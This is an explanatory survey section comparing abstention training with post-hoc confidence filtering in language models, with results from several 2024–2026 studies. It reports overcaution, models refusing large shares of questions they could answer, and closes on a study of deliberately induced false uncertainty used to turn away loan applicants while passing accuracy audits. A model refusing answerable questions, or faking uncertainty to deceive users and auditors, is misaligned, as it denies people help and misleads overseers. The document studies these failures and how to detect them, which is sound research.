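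If a confidence score still ranks answers well on a new subject, a developer can grade a sample of answers on that subject and use the grades to choose a new threshold. A model that has learned to write "I don't know" often provides no such score, so correcting how often it abstains may take a different prompt or more training. Neither remedy helps with the wrong answer "Sydney", which has the same confidence as a correct answer, so no threshold can separate the two.

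## What does abstention training cost, and does it beat filtering answers afterwards?

A model trained to say "I don't know" sometimes says it about things it knows. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer trivia questions ten times each and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right, which was the case for 45% of the 11,313 test questions. They then fine-tuned the model on other questions, using one of its own right answers as the target for each known question and a fixed refusal for the rest.

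After this training, the model declined 43% of the test questions that it had earlier answered correctly ten times out of ten, but it gave wrong answers to only 6% of all the questions. The 43% understates the loss, because questions the model had answered correctly nine times out of ten counted as unknown, so declining them counted as a success. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on labels from a different model, Baichuan 2, it declined 81% of the questions it knew, partly because those labels called for more refusals.

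Direct preference optimisation reduced the loss. This method shows the model pairs of replies and trains it to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. The pairs ranked the right answer above "I don't know" for questions the model could answer, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer for the rest. The first kind of pair directly discourages needless refusals, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only gives the model replies to imitate.

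The table shows results as shares of all questions. A refusal counts as justified if the question was not known. The researchers didn't train on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

| Method | Trivia: right answers | Trivia: justified refusals | Natural Questions: right answers | Natural Questions: justified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 37.4% | 29.6% | 19.8% | 41.7% |
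| Fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 15.9% | 54.0% |
| Preference training | 39.3% | 38.6% | 20.9% | 45.6% |

On trivia, preference training increased right answers by more than it reduced justified refusals. On Natural Questions, right answers rose by 5.0 points but justified refusals fell by 8.4, so there the training mostly made the model more likely to answer.

According to Wen and colleagues, Brahman and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning all of a model's weights made it refuse too often and forget general skills. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which makes smaller changes to the weights, eased both problems and still improved abstention. Brahman and colleagues also used preference training to reduce needless refusals, but Wen and colleagues warn that this training can cause such refusals if the preference data favours abstaining.

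In April 2026, An and colleagues still described abstention fine-tuning as liable to make models either too cautious or too ready to answer. An overcautious model can withhold many answers that it used to get right. Before abstention training, the 7-billion-parameter Trust-Align model in *DeclineCraft* correctly answered 52.4% of the 401 answerable questions that it later declined. It correctly answered about 65% of the other 299, so its refusals did fall more often on harder questions.

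### A reward that adapts to the model

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, trace excessive caution in reinforcement learning to a fixed reward for abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention something in between. If R and W are the shares of right and wrong answers among the attempts at a question, an abstention scores above the group's average only when

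abstention reward > R / (R + W).

The right-hand side is the accuracy of the answers given, so training favours abstention on problems that a model usually gets wrong, and the model may stop trying to answer them. Llama 3.1 8B's abstention rate rose to 100% when it was trained on mathematics with an abstention reward of 0.5 or 0.8. Qwen3 8B, which is much better at mathematics, almost never abstained under the same rewards.

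Zeng and colleagues treat both outcomes as failures, but the reward partly encourages the second, because answering earns more than abstaining when most attempts at a problem succeed. Their criticism is stronger when a particular attempt has gone wrong and the model could detect the error.

Their method compares right and wrong answers only with each other. It then gives each abstention the training value of a right answer multiplied by

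γ = (1 − U) × W / (U + W) − U × R / (R + W),

where U is the share of abstentions. With two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, γ is 0.69, so training makes abstaining more likely. With two right answers, one wrong one and five abstentions, γ is −0.35, so training makes it less likely.

On two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, the method raised the accuracy of the answers Llama 3.1 8B gave, from 43.9% to 58.6%, while the model abstained on 47% of the questions. On five multiple-choice parts of AbstentionBench, average abstention recall was 61%, compared with 40% for a fixed reward of 0.5 and zero for the usual reward.

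To check whether the abstentions were sensible, the researchers took the exam questions that Qwen3 8B declined after UCPO training and gave them to a version trained with the usual reward. That version got 46% of them right, compared with 73% of all the questions. The UCPO model was more selective than the Trust-Align model. It still withheld many right answers, though some would have been lucky guesses among four options.

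### One answer rate or many

Filtering answers by confidence allows coverage to be changed at any time by moving the threshold. A model trained to write its own refusals usually has a single coverage level, and retraining it with a different reward may not change it. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, from October 2026, tested this with TruthRL, which gives a reward of 1 for right answers, −1 for wrong ones and normally 0 for abstentions. If abstaining earns r, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should produce thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

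In practice, the three rewards led to almost the same coverage. The researchers trained three models on three sets of questions, and in eight of the nine combinations coverage varied by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 increased the share of questions the model answered from 38% to 46%, when it should have lowered it.

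Lowering the reward for abstaining did not give finer control over how often the model abstained. When an abstention earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, Qwen2.5 7B answered nearly everything. At −0.9, it should have declined only questions it had less than a 5% chance of getting right, but the share of questions it answered dropped sharply, then changed little as the reward rose further. This is probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions.

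Some trained models still allow some control over how cautious they are. RLEC changed that same part of GRPO, and its models then responded to a confidence target in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues instead sampled 16 replies from Qwen3 8B and withheld the answer if any of them was an abstention. This raised the accuracy of the answers given from 81% to 91%, but it takes 16 runs per question and can only make the model more cautious.

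### Comparing methods at the same coverage

Methods are also hard to compare when they answer different shares of questions. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the second, but it also answers just 4.95% correctly, compared with 72%. These figures aren't enough to tell which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

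The October 2026 paper therefore compares methods at matched coverage. If an abstention-trained model answers 70% of the questions, the researchers set the filter's threshold to let through 70% too, then compare the two methods' risk.

At equal coverage, a method can have lower risk for two reasons. It can produce better answers, or it can withhold more of the wrong ones. The researchers separate the two by following what happens to each of the original model's answers:

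errors left = original errors − (errors corrected − right answers spoiled) − errors withheld.

With N questions and coverage c, the system gives cN answers and withholds (1 − c)N. Dividing the equation by cN gives

risk = r₀/c − A − [(1 − c)/c] × D.

Here r₀ is the share of questions that the original model gets wrong when it answers everything. A, the answering ability, is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of answers given. D, the distinguishing ability, is the share of unanswered questions that the original model gets wrong.

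In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, the original model gets 400 wrong. A filter withholds 300 answers, 240 of them wrong, so D is 0.8. That leaves 160 errors among 700 answers, a risk of 22.9%. An abstention-trained model also declines 300 questions, 240 of which the original model would have got wrong. But training has corrected 50 of the other answers and made 15 right ones wrong, so 125 errors remain and the risk is 17.9%. The trained model looks five points better at abstaining, although it chose which questions to decline no better than the filter did.

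This is close to what the researchers found when they compared TruthRL with filters on the untrained models. They averaged D over the nine combinations of model and question set:

| Method | Share of withheld questions the original model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Filter on average token probability | 59.5% |
| Filter on P(True) | 74.8% |
| Filter on semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

TruthRL seemed much better than a weak filter at deciding when to abstain, but it had no advantage over semantic entropy. Its answers improved in all nine cases, with an average A of 5.1 percentage points. The split between A and D is slightly imprecise, because D counts a refusal as correct whenever the original model was wrong, even if training has since taught the model the right answer.

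### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If better answers explain the advantage, a developer could train the model only to answer well and use a filter to decide when to abstain. The researchers call this TAPS, short for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. After training, a probe uses the model's last hidden state to estimate whether each answer is right, and the filter blocks answers that score below a threshold.

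They tested TAPS on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model Qwen3 8B, with short factual questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. All methods started from the same models and used the same training questions. The table shows what percentage of the answers given were wrong, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Coverage differs from row to row, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

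| Abstention training | Its own risk | Original model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS had a mean risk 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower than UCPO. Even a filter on the untrained model beat both. The comparison may be partly unfair to the two methods. It reduced R-Tuning to a yes-or-no decision, although R-Tuning's main version also provides a confidence score, and Zeng and colleagues developed UCPO on mathematics and exam questions rather than obscure facts.

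TruthRL came much closer to TAPS. Averaged over its three abstention rewards, its risk was only 1.5 points higher, and TAPS had the lower risk in 17 of the 27 comparisons. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3 8B, where TAPS had the lower risk in all nine comparisons, by an average of 5 points. With the other two models, TAPS had the lower risk in only eight of 18 comparisons, and its mean risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. When TAPS used semantic entropy instead of a probe, TruthRL at its usual abstention reward of 0 also had the lower average risk, at 26.9% compared with 27.4%.

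The researchers also added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3 8B to filter the model's answers. At low coverage, this combination matched and sometimes beat TAPS on Natural Questions and PopQA, while TAPS did better at higher coverage. So learning to abstain may help when a user wants only the safest answers. But the combination can't raise coverage above TruthRL's own, because a filter can't recover answers to questions where TruthRL abstained.

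Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every case, but it often made Llama's token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy less useful for filtering, because they became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. A developer who combines accuracy training with a probe therefore needs access to hidden states and a new set of graded answers each time the model changes.

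The results cover only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and short questions that all have an answer. The second restriction is more serious because accuracy training doesn't reward a model for noticing a false premise. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a similar reward taught models to stop declining unanswerable problems. A probe trained only on answerable questions may not correct for this, so abstention training could still be better than TAPS on unanswerable ones.

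### A selector on a 14-billion-parameter model

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared abstention training with filtering answers afterwards on Qwen3 14B, with extended reasoning switched off. They used the same scoring as He and colleagues, which at a threshold τ adds 1 − τ for a right answer and subtracts τ for a wrong one. They trained the model by reinforcement learning in four ways, three times each. Separately, they trained a selector, a LoRA-tuned copy of the model that judges whether an answer is right, on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 trivia questions.

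The next table shows results averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning. The simple filter uses the original model's P(True), recalibrated on 500 other trivia questions. The reinforcement learning row shows the best of the four versions.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Risk | Natural Questions: score | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
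| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Simple filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the simple filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. At a threshold of 0.65, both released almost the same share of answers, about 40%, but 16.2% of the selector's were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's. At 0.85, the simple filter released two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released about a fifth. Giving the simple filter the selector's training labels did not help, so the improvement came from learning to judge the question and answer together.

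The comparison with reinforcement learning is less conclusive. Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, and results varied so much between repetitions that Terven and colleagues could not establish a benefit from any of the changes they tested. They don't conclude that reinforcement learning cannot teach abstention. The 12 runs took about 24 hours in total, while the three selectors took under two hours.

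Automatic grading added some noise because it required an exact match with a reference answer. A person reviewed 150 replies with ChatGPT's help and found that 40 marked wrong were right. Correcting these grades barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

On Natural Questions, every method scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have been better. The selector still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but Terven and colleagues had calibrated its confidence on trivia questions. Filtering answers after training therefore doesn't solve the problem of calibration transferring poorly.

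### Guarantees for a threshold

A filter can also come with a statistical guarantee about its error rate. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, start with a sample of graded answers and a fixed list of K possible thresholds. For each threshold, they count the n answers that it would let through and the share of those that are wrong. They then add a margin for bad luck in the sample. The simpler of their two versions uses

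upper bound = observed error rate + √[ln(K/δ) / (2n)].

They choose the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping this bound at or below the user's maximum risk. The true risk is then within that limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose there are 20 thresholds, δ is 0.05, and one threshold lets through 1,000 answers, of which 6% are wrong. The margin is 5.5 points, so the bound is 11.5%. With 4,000 answers and the same error rate, the margin would be 2.7 points and the bound 8.7%. Their second version uses exact binomial probabilities, which usually give a smaller margin.

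The method works with any confidence score that ranks answers reasonably well, even a badly calibrated one. Dong and Shinnou tested it with semantic entropy on seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. When they used the exact version on trivia questions and set the maximum risk to 10%, Llama 3.1 8B answered 94% of the questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. Qwen2.5 3B could answer only 52%, with an error rate of 8.6%.

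Sometimes no threshold qualifies, and the method reports that the requested risk can't be achieved. This happened in all 100 trials with Vicuna 7B, an older model, when the researchers requested a risk of 5% on a set of common-sense questions.

The guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same source as the graded sample, so it would not have covered Terven and colleagues' move from trivia to Natural Questions. It also depends on the grading, and for trivia Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if a program scored it as similar enough to the reference answer. In their experiments, they also tried every confidence score in the sample as a threshold and left out the correction for K, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to the thresholds they report.

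A developer could use the same formula to put an upper bound on the error rate of an abstention-trained model, but would have no threshold to adjust if the bound were too high.

### Making a model look unsure on purpose

Abstention can also be used as an excuse to turn people away. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that doesn't want certain applicants but avoids rejecting them openly, because that might attract a regulator's attention. The lender trains its model to report low confidence for those people, so the system sends their applications to a slow and demanding review, where many may give up.

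The researchers showed that such training works on several kinds of classifier. In one test on loan data, they made a classifier unsure about people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted to borrow for home improvements. It still correctly predicted whether these people would repay in 94% of cases. Its overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an audit that measured only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

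The manipulation can be detected by checking calibration, because the model's accuracy on the chosen people is far higher than its confidence. In the proposed check, an auditor runs the model on a reference set of cases and compares confidence with accuracy in each confidence range. In the loan test, the overall calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029, and the error in the affected range was 0.114.

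A dishonest operator could give the auditor false confidence scores, so the check also uses a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic method lets the operator prove that the scores came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights.

The check doesn't work if the reference set contains too few people from the targeted group, and it is worse at detecting milder manipulation. It also can't establish intent, since models that nobody has manipulated are often badly calibrated too. Rabanser and colleagues say that failing the check should prompt further investigation rather than count as proof.

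Computing the proof took about 0.4 seconds per case for the small loan model and more than five minutes per picture for an image classifier, so it would presumably be impractical for a language model with billions of weights. A chatbot that writes "I don't know" may not report any confidence to check. In that case, an auditor would have to make it answer the questions it declined and count how many it got right.
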